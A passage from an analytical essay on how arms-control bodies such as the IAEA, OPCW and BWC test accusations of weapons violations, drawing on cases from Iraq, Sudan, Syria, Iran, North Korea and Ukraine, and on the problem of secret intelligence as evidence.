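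Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the September referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Both can veto new measures in the Security Council, so the referral is unlikely to lead to any. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that in early November Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Iran was under threat of attack. When the Board met on 19 November, Grossi said that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

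### Did the finding restrain Iran's accusers or help them?

The wording of the 2025 resolution supports the view that the Board restrained the accusing governments. Western officials suspected that the uranium traces came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, but Israel's case for bombing needed a more urgent threat. The Board endorsed only what the inspectors could support: missing material, poor answers and an account that nobody could check. It did not declare that an Iranian bomb was imminent, even if a government wanted it to.

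But people can still use a narrow finding as a pretext by describing it inaccurately. The headline "UN watchdog finds Iran in breach of nuclear obligations" is true, but many readers would take it to mean that Iran was making a bomb. The resolution's third finding makes that misreading easier because it connects missing assurances about uranium to "international peace and security". That phrase comes from the Agency's Statute and does not authorise any action, but the Security Council also uses it before imposing sanctions or approving force.

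The opposing view is that the finding lent authority to an attack the Board had not authorised. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to the resolution and used it to justify war. The one-day gap between the vote and the strikes is suggestive but weak evidence by itself. A large air campaign takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the plan almost certainly predated the vote. The vote could still have determined the date, won over a hesitant ally or given Israel a public argument for a decision it had already taken.

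Dated Israeli records would help distinguish these possibilities. If Israel's leaders chose the day for operational reasons, such as weather or aircraft readiness, and ordered the attack to go ahead whatever happened in Vienna, the vote did not cause it. If commanders had orders to wait for the result, or Israel planned to postpone the attack if the resolution failed, the vote mattered a great deal.

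Proof that Israel chose the date weeks earlier would not rule out a role for the resolution. The Board meets every June, and in November it had asked for a report by spring. Anyone planning an attack could therefore have predicted roughly when a vote would come and chosen a date after it.

If the resolution's American, British, French or German sponsors knew of a planned attack when they drafted it, their talk of an opportunity for Iran would look much less sincere. Messages showing that they expected months of further diplomacy would make it look more sincere. The American strikes came nine days after the vote, and useful records would show whether officials relied on the finding when they decided to join in or only when they explained the decision.

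The cancelled visit to Isfahan is evidence against the idea that the attackers were mainly waiting for answers. Israel could have let the inspectors go to the new plant first, although it may have expected Iran to show them very little. But this is evidence about Israel's motives, not those of the 19 governments that voted for the resolution, many of which may have wanted exactly what it called for.

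Both views can be partly right, because the Board kept its own accusation narrow while other governments were free to use it to support a broader one. The claim that the finding gave Israel something to cite has some support, but showing that Israel would not have attacked without it would require the kind of records described above. The resolution does not say that the Board's finding did not establish a weapons programme and gave no state a right to use force. Including that statement probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, but it would have made the finding much harder to quote as a reason for it.

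### A majority can share a motive

Requiring a collective finding does stop a lone accuser. If Norland has only a rumour about Sarrow's uranium, it must first interest the inspectors, who will look for traces themselves, and then persuade a majority of governments, most of which have no quarrel with Sarrow. A minister whose only evidence was an anonymous post would fail. Norland's navy would have little more success, because the IAEA decides where its inspectors go and Norland has no right to send an observer with them.

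The vote is a weaker safeguard when the accuser has many allies. Most Board decisions need only a majority of the members present and voting, so abstentions don't count. Suppose 12 of the 35 members always side with Norland and 6 with Sarrow. If the other 17 abstain to avoid taking sides, Norland gets its finding by 12 votes to 6. Those 12 votes also add little to the evidence if all 12 governments rely on Norland's briefing.

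Under the two-thirds rule of the OPCW's Executive Council, the IAEA's 35-member board would have needed 24 votes, so the 2025 finding against Iran would have failed by five votes and the 2026 referral by one. The sponsors would have had to win over more of the states that abstained, which would make a pretext harder to present as the world's judgment. But 12 governments could have blocked either decision by abstaining, even if Grossi's report was entirely correct.

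The Board also lets interested parties vote. Iraq had a seat in 1991 and cast the only vote against the finding on itself. In September 2026 the United States was at war with Iran and co-sponsored the resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council. Excluding the accuser, as the CWC does when its Council votes on blocking an inspection, would not have changed the result in 2026, because 22 of the 23 votes in favor would have remained, still a large majority. Excluding a belligerent's allies is harder, because a treaty would first have to define "ally".

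The staff's report is the accused's main protection from a hostile majority. The Board could ask Grossi for an assessment of Iran but couldn't write it. Still, the staff's work isn't completely separate from the Board's. Findlay describes how the staff informally brief governments before a formal report, which lets the Director General gauge whether the Board is ready to hear that a state has broken its agreement. This protects the Agency from rushing to judgement, but it also gives governments a chance to show which conclusion they would welcome.

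Once the Board has made a finding, the accused may also struggle to have it lifted, because the Agency has no set procedure for closing a case. The Security Council ended the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq in 2007 without declaring the country back in compliance. Iraq had to wait until 2010 for a favourable letter from the Director General, after which the Council lifted the remaining weapons-related sanctions. A majority can therefore keep a state under suspicion by never agreeing to close the old case, without making a new accusation.

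## What happens when an accuser goes around the procedure?

The main objection to formal safeguards against pretexts is that they bind only governments that use the procedure, and a government with a pretext has good reason not to. If Norland wants to bomb Sarrow's pesticide plant, its president can accuse Sarrow at a press conference in the morning and send the aircraft that night. Because Norland never requests an inspection, the Executive Council has no request to block and no inspection to charge Norland for.

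Four cases test the objection. The United States acted without a treaty inspection in 1998 and 2018, and stopped waiting for the inspectors in 2003. In 2022, Russia used every procedure the Biological Weapons Convention offers, but only after months of public accusations.

| | Sudan, 1998 | Iraq, 2002–03 | Syria, 2018 | Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | A Khartoum factory made an ingredient of nerve agent | Iraq had banned weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme | Syria gassed civilians in Douma, and three sites served its chemical weapons programme | The US funded biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories |
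| Evidence shown | A soil sample collected by US agents | Papers about uranium from Niger, and purchases of aluminium tubes | Accounts and images of the attack, but mainly the accusers' own intelligence on the sites | A patent, laboratory papers and funding records |
| Procedure available | An inquiry by the Security Council | UN and IAEA inspections, already under way | A challenge inspection | A consultative meeting, then a complaint to the Security Council |
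| What institutions did | Discussed a mission but sent none | Exposed the Niger papers and found no revived nuclear programme | Reported one site clean before the strikes, and sent a team to Douma | Met without reaching consensus, then declined to investigate |
| Outcome | Missiles had already destroyed the factory | Invasion 13 days after the inspectors' report | Strikes before the team reached Douma | The war and the accusations continued |

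### A soil sample from Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, two weeks after bombs killed more than 200 people at American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The U.S. government linked the plant to Osama bin Laden. Its main public evidence was soil that officials said contained EMPTA, a chemical formed late in the production of the nerve agent VX.

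Sudan did not join the CWC until 1999, so the United States could not have demanded a challenge inspection. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons, but this charge was about production. That left the Security Council, and Sudan, the accused, went there itself. Within three days, its mission to the United Nations (1998) sent the Council four documents meant to refute the charge. Arab states then circulated a draft resolution demanding an investigation. The Mail & Guardian reported that the United States called an investigation unnecessary, saying its intelligence had already proved the case. In October, Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (1998), heard that diplomats were still discussing a fact-finding mission. Sudan's mission asked again for a commission of inquiry in November, but the Council never sent one.

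People argued over a soil sample that only the United States held. The OPCW's rules would have provided a duplicate sample and independent laboratories. According to the socialist news site WSWS (1998), the New York Times reported that the OPCW had contradicted the American claim that EMPTA has no legitimate commercial use. That made EMPTA in the soil weaker evidence of a weapon, but it didn't show whether the chemical was there or how it had arrived. A year after the strike, Sudan's mission forwarded to the Council a Washington Post article headlined "U.S. wasn't sure plant had nerve gas role".

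Some evidence also supports the American side. The New York Review of Books describes later court testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, an al-Qaeda defector, as partial but striking support for the claim that al-Qaeda was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. But that claim could just as well be true of a workshop elsewhere in the city. The United States never proved its charge against the factory, and no neutral body tested it. Inspectors who tested fresh soil from the same spot might at least have settled whether the chemical was there.

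### What inspectors told the Council about Iraq

In November 2002 the Security Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to disarm, and inspections ran from 27 November until 17 March 2003, according to the IAEA (2003). The nuclear part of the American and British case relied heavily on the claims that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and that it wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

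ElBaradei, who then led the Agency, answered both on 7 March in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, which reported 218 inspections at 141 sites. His staff had compared the format, contents and signatures of the Niger papers with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the papers were "not authentic". Outside experts agreed. Unnamed sources told CNN (2003) that one letter carried a "childlike" version of the president's signature and that another, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years.

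The claim that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges took more work to check. President Bush had made it in two major speeches, as Warrick (2003) pointed out in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The inspectors brought in centrifuge manufacturing experts and went through design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. They found that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that committees had changed the specifications each time they took up the struggling project. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

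After three months of inspections in Iraq, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also said that questions about magnets were still open and that inspections should continue.

In private, American intelligence conceded the point about the Niger papers almost at once. The CIA's *Iraq* (2003), a memo of 11 March, did not dispute ElBaradei's conclusion and said the United States had expressed concern about the papers when it handed them over in February. Secretary of State Colin Powell was more casual on the American television programme Meet the Press (2003), where he said, "If that information is inaccurate, fine." He said the purpose of the tubes was still an open question and that a European government had just supplied new information about them. A week later, on the same programme, Vice President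 Dick Cheney said, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong."

Powell and Cheney did have a serious argument. The IAEA had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so a clean report in 2003 was not conclusive, although the letter was still a forgery. The nuclear charge was also only part of the case. Powell cited a long list of unresolved questions that ElBaradei's report could not answer, including what had happened to Iraq's anthrax. The list came from Hans Blix, who by then led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons.

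Cheney said that even if Saddam Hussein gave up everything the next day, he would start again as soon as the world looked away. Asked whether Saddam would therefore have to disarm completely and leave the country, Cheney said this was the only acceptable outcome he could think of. By then no inspection result could have satisfied him, so although he may well have believed the nuclear charge, he was not using it to find out whether Iraq complied.

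The invasion began on 20 March. American search teams later found neither an active nuclear programme nor stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

### Missiles before inspectors in Syria

Syria had joined the CWC in 2013, so any other member could demand a challenge inspection there. On 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France instead struck three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. The OPCW had dispatched its fact-finding team two days earlier. Security problems kept the team out of Douma for almost a week after it arrived in Syria.

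Since November 2016, the OPCW's Executive Council had required two inspections a year at one of the targets, the Barzah research centre outside Damascus. Greengarden notes that three weeks before the strikes, the Director-General reported that the two most recent inspections had found no sign of chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules and no activity that broke Syria's obligations. Greengarden argues that the United States should have asked for a challenge inspection of the site.

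The clean reports were weaker evidence than they seem. Syria had more than five weeks between the first notice and the first visit, the inspectors did not see every area on that visit, and chlorine is not a scheduled chemical. A challenge inspection would have given Syria less time to prepare. Under the treaty's timetable, inspectors could have been inside Barzah by about 13 April if a request had been filed on 8 April, although that is optimistic given Syria's record of delay.

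This probably would not have changed the decision. The three governments wanted to punish one attack and deter the next, and an empty laboratory at Barzah would not have shown who dropped chlorine on an apartment building. The OPCW later attributed the attack to the Syrian air force, so the allies were probably right about the more serious half of their accusation. That finding does not show that Barzah was involved, and the allies never had to prove their claim about it to an international body.

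### Russia takes its charge to Geneva

By June 2022 Russia had taken its accusation about Ukrainian laboratories to the Security Council three times, to the Conference on Disarmament and to several press conferences, apparently without putting any questions to the accused. Zanders dates Russia's first written questions to the United States to 13 June, more than three months after the public charge. The United States replied that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable", asked for legible copies and promised an answer within 30 days of getting them. Russia refused, and the next day it requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention.

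Members had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading crop-eating insects. The chair reported afterwards that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had prevented any definitive conclusion.

The 2022 meeting took place in private and kept no summary records, but governments could publish their own papers, and they produced more than 70. Russia relied on four main points, according to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*:

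- An American patent that, Russia said, could have uses in biological warfare.
- Collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that, Russia said, had little to do with local diseases.
- A Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol.
- Money for Ukraine from a Pentagon agency that works on reducing weapons threats.

The United States and Ukraine answered with statements and technical briefings. Lentzos reviewed what the 90 governments present had said or published. Only Russia alleged that the two countries had broken the treaty. Eight governments, including China and Iran, supported Russia's right to ask and said the accused had questions to answer, while 42 rejected the allegations. Another 12 expressed support for the treaty without taking a side, and 25 put no view on record.

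This was a heavy defeat for Russia, but it was not quite a judgment by the treaty's membership as a whole, because fewer than half of the members attended and 37 of those that did took no public position on the charge. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) gives the result in one sentence: "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome".

### The complaint to the Security Council

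Under Article VI of the BWC, a member that "finds" another in breach and complains to the Security Council should include "all possible evidence". Members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the treaty does not describe how one would work. Russia became the first government to use the article on 24 October 2022.

Russia submitted a 310-page dossier, which Lentzos says contained the same information it had presented in Geneva. It also drafted the resolution, which would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, to report by 30 November. Mexico called the 28-day deadline unrealistic. The draft named no chair and set out no methods. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing from a research group that follows the Council, noted that the inquiry would have been the Council's first investigation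 of an alleged breach of the treaty. Several members suggested adding a precise mandate and procedures, but Russia reportedly did not adopt these suggestions.

On 2 November Russia and China voted for the draft. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so the draft would have failed even without a veto. According to Zanders, the ten had agreed beforehand to abstain together to avoid appearing divided.

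Norway's deputy ambassador, Heimerback (2022), said her country abstained to protect "future good faith requests". Norway had read the dossier and found mostly Russia's assertions and interpretations. The documents in it suggested that the American and Ukrainian work was peaceful. She said Russia had not shown "probable cause" for an investigation, and that it was "deeply problematic" for the accuser to write the resolution on its own complaint. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" first, meaning evidence strong enough to need an answer.

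Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 members thought the allegations lacked evidence, but the meeting summary, the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022), supports a smaller number. Seven members plainly said that evidence was lacking, and Brazil and Ghana came close to saying it. India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates talked mainly about the treaty and its procedures. The summary does not list Gabon, which had favoured an investigation six days earlier, among the speakers.

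### What a treaty without inspectors can settle

The BWC's procedures worked adequately for questions that could be answered from documents. Any government could read the patent and the funding records and decide whether they supported Russia's claims. The meeting also made public how few governments shared Russia's conclusion.

But neither body could establish what was in the laboratories' freezers. UN officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but they had not checked. Russia objected that they relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not verify them. Investigators arriving late could not have ruled out tampering at laboratories in areas Russia had occupied, where it said it had found incriminating papers.

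The treaty also had no way to close the case. The review conference in December 2022 could not agree on a final declaration, partly because Russia would not accept the outcomes in Geneva and New York. In August 2023 Russia told other members that its questions were still pending and that it could restart the consultations if it obtained new evidence.

An honest accuser would have done little better. If the United States really had been making weapons in Ukraine, it could have vetoed an investigation even if the proposal had won the nine votes it needed. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it, but the Council has rarely applied that rule.

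Permanent inspectors could have compared the microbe collections with Ukraine's disease records and reported their findings, much as the IAEA did with the tubes. Russia would probably have rejected an unwelcome finding, as it rejected the others. But the governments that stayed silent in Geneva would have had better evidence than two sets of slides.

### Is a rebuttal worth having?

Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can supply a rebuttal people trust. ElBaradei's findings on the Niger papers were so specific that the accuser's own intelligence agency accepted them within four days. But the findings did nothing to restrain the United States, because the people they convinced were not the ones deciding whether to invade.

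Inspectors' findings seem to be much harder to dismiss when they are detailed. The OPCW had a clean result for Barzah on file before the missile strikes, but Greengarden complains that its reports were vague about which chemicals the inspectors had tested for and how much of the site they had seen. That made the result easy to set aside. To dismiss ElBaradei's detailed account of the tubes, a government had to explain away decades of rocket designs or attack the IAEA's record, as Cheney did.

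A good rebuttal can also help inspectors in future disputes. In a later Meet the Press interview, Cheney cited the IAEA's inspections as the source of much of the information on Iran and called the Agency a body "most people wouldn't question". His interviewer reminded him that he had once questioned it himself. This single remark doesn't prove that the Agency gained its authority by being right about Iraq, but it suggests that a government that dismisses inspectors in one dispute may want their support in a later one.

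### Can a procedure deny an accuser allies and legal cover?

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Proof that another state has broken an arms control treaty does not by itself justify force on either ground. An accuser that wants the Council's authorisation still has to win votes, which gives a procedure some power. Russia needed nine votes for its proposed commission, but only China joined it in voting in favour.

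The United States and Britain also wanted the Council's backing in 2003. Two days after ElBaradei's report, Powell could not say whether they had nine votes for a resolution setting Iraq a deadline, and he expected France to oppose it. They dropped the resolution and invaded, arguing that earlier resolutions made the invasion legal, an argument many governments rejected.

The inspectors deserve only part of the credit for that refusal. France and Russia had opposed the war before ElBaradei spoke, and on 1 March, six days before his report, Turkey's parliament had failed to approve the deployment of American troops. But visible progress in the inspections gave reluctant governments an alternative to war that they could propose. President Jacques Chirac of France suggested giving Iraq another 30 or 60 days, and Cheney had to argue publicly against waiting.

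The other two American cases count against the claim. A Reuters headline from the day after the 1998 strikes, listed by the Acronym Institute (1998), reads "allies rally round Clinton". In 2018 Britain and France joined the attack while the fact-finding team was still on its way to Douma. Both cases involved brief missile strikes that needed neither a foreign parliament's consent nor a UN vote, so the United States could carry them out without the support it risked by going around the procedure. The risk of losing allies is a better check on an accuser that needs foreign bases, a long campaign or sanctions that other countries will enforce.

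### What does a refusal to file reveal?

An accuser's failure to use a treaty's procedure is weak evidence of a pretext if honest accusers rarely use it either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one accusation in five is a pretext. If every pretextual accuser and 95% of honest ones avoid filing, then learning that an accuser hasn't filed raises the chance of a pretext only from 20% to 21%. If 90% of pretextual accusers avoid filing but only 30% of honest ones do, the chance rises to 43%.

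No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the failure to request one of Barzah revealed almost nothing about American, British or French motives. Such a failure would reveal more if governments used the procedure routinely, which supports Britain's old argument for regular use.

The American opposition to an inquiry into Al-Shifa was more informative, because the strike was over, Sudan was asking for investigators, and the United States had said its proof was conclusive. The opposition mainly suggests that the United States doubted its evidence would persuade others or feared exposing a source. It cannot show that the charge was false, and al-Fadl's testimony is a reason not to assume that it was.

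Russia's case shows that filing a complaint does not prove good faith either, since the complaint gave Russia more meetings at which to repeat the charge. Its conduct after filing showed its bad faith. For example, it refused to send legible documents, and it brought the same evidence to New York after that evidence had failed in Geneva. These details became known because Russia had to deal with the accused and with other governments under the treaty.

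Other governments can learn just as much from when an accuser shares its evidence. According to the CIA memo, Iraqi interest in foreign uranium was central to a British government paper in the autumn of 2002. President Bush repeated the charge to Congress in late January 2003. The IAEA received the Niger papers from the United States only in February, along with a private warning that the CIA "could not confirm these reports", and had exposed them by 7 March. Other governments could reasonably have asked in the autumn why the accusers were telling the public about uranium before showing the inspectors their documents. An honest government might have had a good reason, such as protecting a source who would be killed if the papers were traced.

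## How can an accusation be tested when its evidence is secret?

Suppose Norland knows about nerve agent at the pesticide plant because it has tapped the plant manager's phone. If Norland plays a recording to the Executive Council, Sarrow will soon hear of it, the manager will change phones, and Norland will learn nothing more from his calls. If the source were an informer inside the plant, exposure could get him killed. If the recording came from an ally, the ally may have forbidden Norland to share it.

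Even a summary of the evidence can expose its source. If Norland announces that Sarrow's defence minister approved production on 3 May, and only four people were in the room, Sarrow has very few suspects.

A government that has invented its evidence can give the same reasons for secrecy as one whose evidence is real. Other states therefore learn almost nothing from being told that the evidence is too sensitive to show.

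Secrecy can also keep a government from discovering that the evidence it relies on is fabricated. Before the 2003 Iraq war, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had put germ factories on trucks. Colin Powell repeated the story to the Security Council in February 2003, although American intelligence officers did not question Curveball themselves until 2004. UN inspectors went to the site he had described the same month as Powell's speech and found a wall across the route he had said the trucks used. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

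### The disclosure dilemma

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods, so even an honest accuser may keep its evidence secret. They argue that an international organisation can help in these cases because it can analyse intelligence and act on it without sharing it more widely. Scholars had usually valued such organisations for making information public.

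Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

The increase in sharing is consistent with fear of exposure having held governments back. The fall in secret facilities is harder to attribute to increased sharing. In the 1990s the Cold War had ended, UN inspectors were dismantling Iraq's programme, South Africa had given up its bombs, and the IAEA was gaining wider inspection rights, any of which could have reduced the number of secret facilities.

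Even if governments share more intelligence, some of it may be false. A member state gave the IAEA the forged Niger papers in confidence. Carnegie and Carson also point out that the arrangement gives governments with intelligence some subtle leverage over the organisation. If Norland has good satellites and Sarrow has none, Norland can decide which of its rivals the inspectors hear about. Even if every tip were true, the inspectors would still spend their time on Norland's rivals.

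Governments sometimes keep quiet about a violation even when revealing it would put no source at risk. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule, because it shows how many states are cheating and makes the cheating look more threatening to everyone else. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively.

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, warns that sharing intelligence is dangerous for verification bodies as well as for intelligence agencies, but considers it critical to effective verification. The standard example of the danger is the UN's inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, whose reputation suffered badly when it emerged that the United States had used their operation to spy.

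### What a request must contain

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires an accuser to supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, but the accuser largely decides what is appropriate. It also knows that the Director-General must send the request to the accused state before the inspectors arrive, so the accused state will see anything it includes within days.

The CTBT is stricter about the kind of evidence. Paragraph 37 of its Article IV, in the text published by the Government of Canada, says that a request must rest on one or both of these:

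- data from the treaty's own monitoring network
- relevant technical information from a state's national technical means, gathered in line with "generally recognized principles of international law"

To start an inspection, Norland could rely on evidence from its own seismometers or satellites, but a defector's story or a stolen memo would not be enough, however convincing. This rules out some of the evidence that is easiest to invent, since other governments can compare a seismic trace with the shared network's readings but can't check what an informer says he overheard. The drawback is that a true warning from a defector cannot start an inspection unless a sensor has also detected something.

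The condition about international law could be hard to apply. Sarrow might object that Norland got its data by hacking a Sarrow laboratory. The Council would then have to judge the legality of a method that Norland won't describe, and it has only 96 hours to decide on the inspection.

The Director-General must send a CTBT request to the accused state within six hours and to every other member within 24, even faster than under the CWC. Neither treaty lets an accuser attach an annex that only the staff may read.

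The CTBT and the Chemical Weapons Convention both have confidentiality rules. The CTBT's rules mainly protect what inspectors learn about the host's factories and bases. The OPCW's policy is broader and covers confidential information that member states give it, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). An accuser could share secret evidence with the Secretariat under that policy, although an intelligence agency might hesitate because two inspectors broke the confidentiality rules over the Douma investigation.

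The CWC also has a procedure that might suit secret evidence. An accuser can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from the accused state, and can request a further one if it finds the first inadequate. The Council may then ask the Director-General to form a group of experts, who "examine all available information and data" and send the Council a factual report. Norland could show its file to these experts without publishing it. But the treaty does not specify how they would protect the file or whether Sarrow could demand to see it.

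### Satellite pictures of North Korea

North Korea is the best-known case in which a board looked at secret evidence for itself. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. The inspectors' own samples from Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, indicated that it had done so several times.

American satellite photographs suggested that the waste from the other occasions might be at two undeclared sites at Yongbyon. In the photographs, taken over a period of time, North Korea appeared to have buried or disguised the structures there. The Agency showed the pictures to the Board of Governors in a closed session on 22 February 1993, and three days later the Board demanded access to both sites.

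North Korea said the sites were military and objected that the Agency was using intelligence from its enemy. In March it announced it was leaving the nuclear treaty. The inspectors never got to take samples at the two sites, so nobody has confirmed what the pictures showed.

The pictures persuaded the Board partly because it didn't have to rely on them alone. The inspectors had already found a discrepancy using samples they had collected themselves, and it would have needed an explanation even if the United States had faked the photographs. The United States also showed the images to 35 governments, including some that were not its friends, which would have been risky if the images were forged.

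### The documents Iran could not copy

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA a set of documents that they said came from an Iranian laptop. The documents described what the Agency called "alleged studies": work on high explosives, uranium conversion, and fitting a new payload into the nose of a missile. The collection eventually grew to more than a thousand pages.

Iran saw only part of the evidence. The Agency reported in 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. It asked the governments that had supplied the documents to ease the restrictions, which were making detailed discussions with Iran harder. Without a copy, an Iranian engineer who is shown a drawing can say that it is wrong but can't check it against his own archive.

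Iran called the documents forgeries and pointed out that they carried no secrecy stamps. It did not dispute that some of the details were accurate, but said the work was civilian or for conventional weapons. The journalist Gareth Porter later argued that the missile drawings showed an old nose cone that Iran was already replacing. Defenders of the documents replied that a team working in 2002 or 2003 could well have used the older design. These arguments did not settle the matter, but people could have this debate only because some of the documents' content had become public.

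The Agency tested the claims in the documents one by one, and added intelligence from other member states and its own inquiries. It published its case in 2011, under 12 headings, and its final assessment in December 2015. The results were mixed, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* sets out:

- Iran's explanation for its work on detonators did not fit the dates.
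- Some of the evidence on neutron sources, which can start a nuclear explosion, was "weaker than previously considered".
- Activity at the Gchine uranium mine was consistent with what Iran had told the Agency.
- On preparations for a nuclear test, the Agency had received nothing new since 2011.

Iran said one building at the Parchin military base had stored chemicals for making explosives. Samples and satellite images did not support that, but Iran had rebuilt much of the site since the Agency asked for access in 2012, and the Agency reached no firm conclusion about what had happened there.

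The Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, disputed some findings and said that the research had always been peaceful or for conventional weapons. The assessment is good evidence that the documents described something real, but it does not authenticate every page. An accuser could in principle slip a few forged pages into a genuine file.

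A later leak was easier to test. In 2018 Israel stole an archive of documents on Iran's old weapons programme and shared it with the Agency. Inspectors visited three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020, and their samples showed that processed uranium had been present at all three. The Board could then rely on the samples instead of having to trust an archive supplied by Iran's enemy. That investigation led to the 2025 finding against Iran.

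The swab results were still open to dispute. At Marivan, one of the three places, Iran attributed the uranium to a mine and laboratory that another country had run there, and the Agency accepted this explanation as "possible".

### What has anyone been able to check about Sudan?

The United States accused Sudan under a 1991 American law on chemical and biological weapons. The April 2025 determination, as Flatoff quotes it, states that Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024. The quoted sentence does not specify a chemical, place or date. In March 2026, the United States repeated the conclusion to the OPCW's Executive Council without giving evidence, and warned that it might reconsider its approach to Sudan's seat on the Council.

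In June 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, used the CWC's clarification procedure to ask Sudan for an explanation. Sudan's replies reached member states the same month. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), the Secretariat had not received "any sufficiently substantiated elements" about the allegations by July. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported in March that no sufficiently substantiated request for further work had arrived either.

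In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, asked any state with relevant information to share it with the Secretariat, Sputnik reported. This suggests that the United States had still not given the staff evidence they could use, a year and a half after its determination. The United States may have shown some evidence to allies. The UK government told the Council in July 2025 that it was deeply concerned by the American determination, but outsiders can't tell whether Britain had seen the evidence or was trusting Washington.

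Sudan says it hasn't seen the evidence either. According to the Sudan Tribune, its foreign ministry first said the United States was willing to provide the data. The ministry later complained that Washington had supplied no physical or technical evidence and had ignored Sudan's invitations to send experts. But the Sudan Tribune (2026) also reports that in late June Sudan's envoy told the UN Security Council that an American team had already inspected four relevant sites. Perhaps the invitations were for a further visit. If the envoy was right, the two governments know much more about the dispute than they have told the OPCW.

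The public evidence came from journalists and former OPCW officials. France 24 reported that aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and on the Al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 13 September. In September 2026, Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) revealed an inquiry by the former officials. According to allAfrica, two of the inquiry's eight witnesses, interviewed separately in Nairobi, described an aircraft over the refinery, barrel-like objects and strange smells. About 20 workers then developed breathing problems and went to the refinery's clinic.

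Harding (2026) reports in *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* that the inquiry reached no firm conclusion, but two of the former officials thought the substance might have been chlorine, and former investigators called the circumstantial evidence in the refinery case "very strong". The inquiry's report listed evidence that could resolve more of the case, such as the clinic's records, testimony from the workers who fell ill, and the identity of the aircraft.

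The Washington Post's documents, which describe a stockpile of chemical munitions, came from unnamed Middle Eastern security officials. Several governments in the region back one side or the other in Sudan's war, so it matters which government those officials served. The New York Times published its own investigation on the same day. If both newspapers relied on the same officials, neither report would independently confirm the other.

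Sudan denies the charge. In July 2026 it said that it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW and had never meant its national committee to replace the treaty's procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that Sudan told the treaty's annual conference in November that the committee had begun to verify the claims. Belgium had already complained that Sudan's answers did not match the gravity of the published information, according to Sky News Arabia's *5 دول تصعّد ضد بورتسودان داخل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026).

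Witness accounts and France 24's reporting, which don't depend on the American evidence, make it fairly likely that something toxic fell on the refinery. The American evidence remains as untested as it was in April 2025. France 24's accusation is more useful than the American one because it gave dates and places, not just a year and a country, so investigators can look for flight logs and medical records for 13 September 2024.

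### Who should see the secret?

An accuser that won't publish its evidence still has several ways to let somebody check the accusation. They differ mainly in who sees the original material.

| Remedy | Who sees the original | What the accused gets | Inventions it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiding in the secretariat | A few staff | Questions from the staff | Those that clash with the staff's own records |
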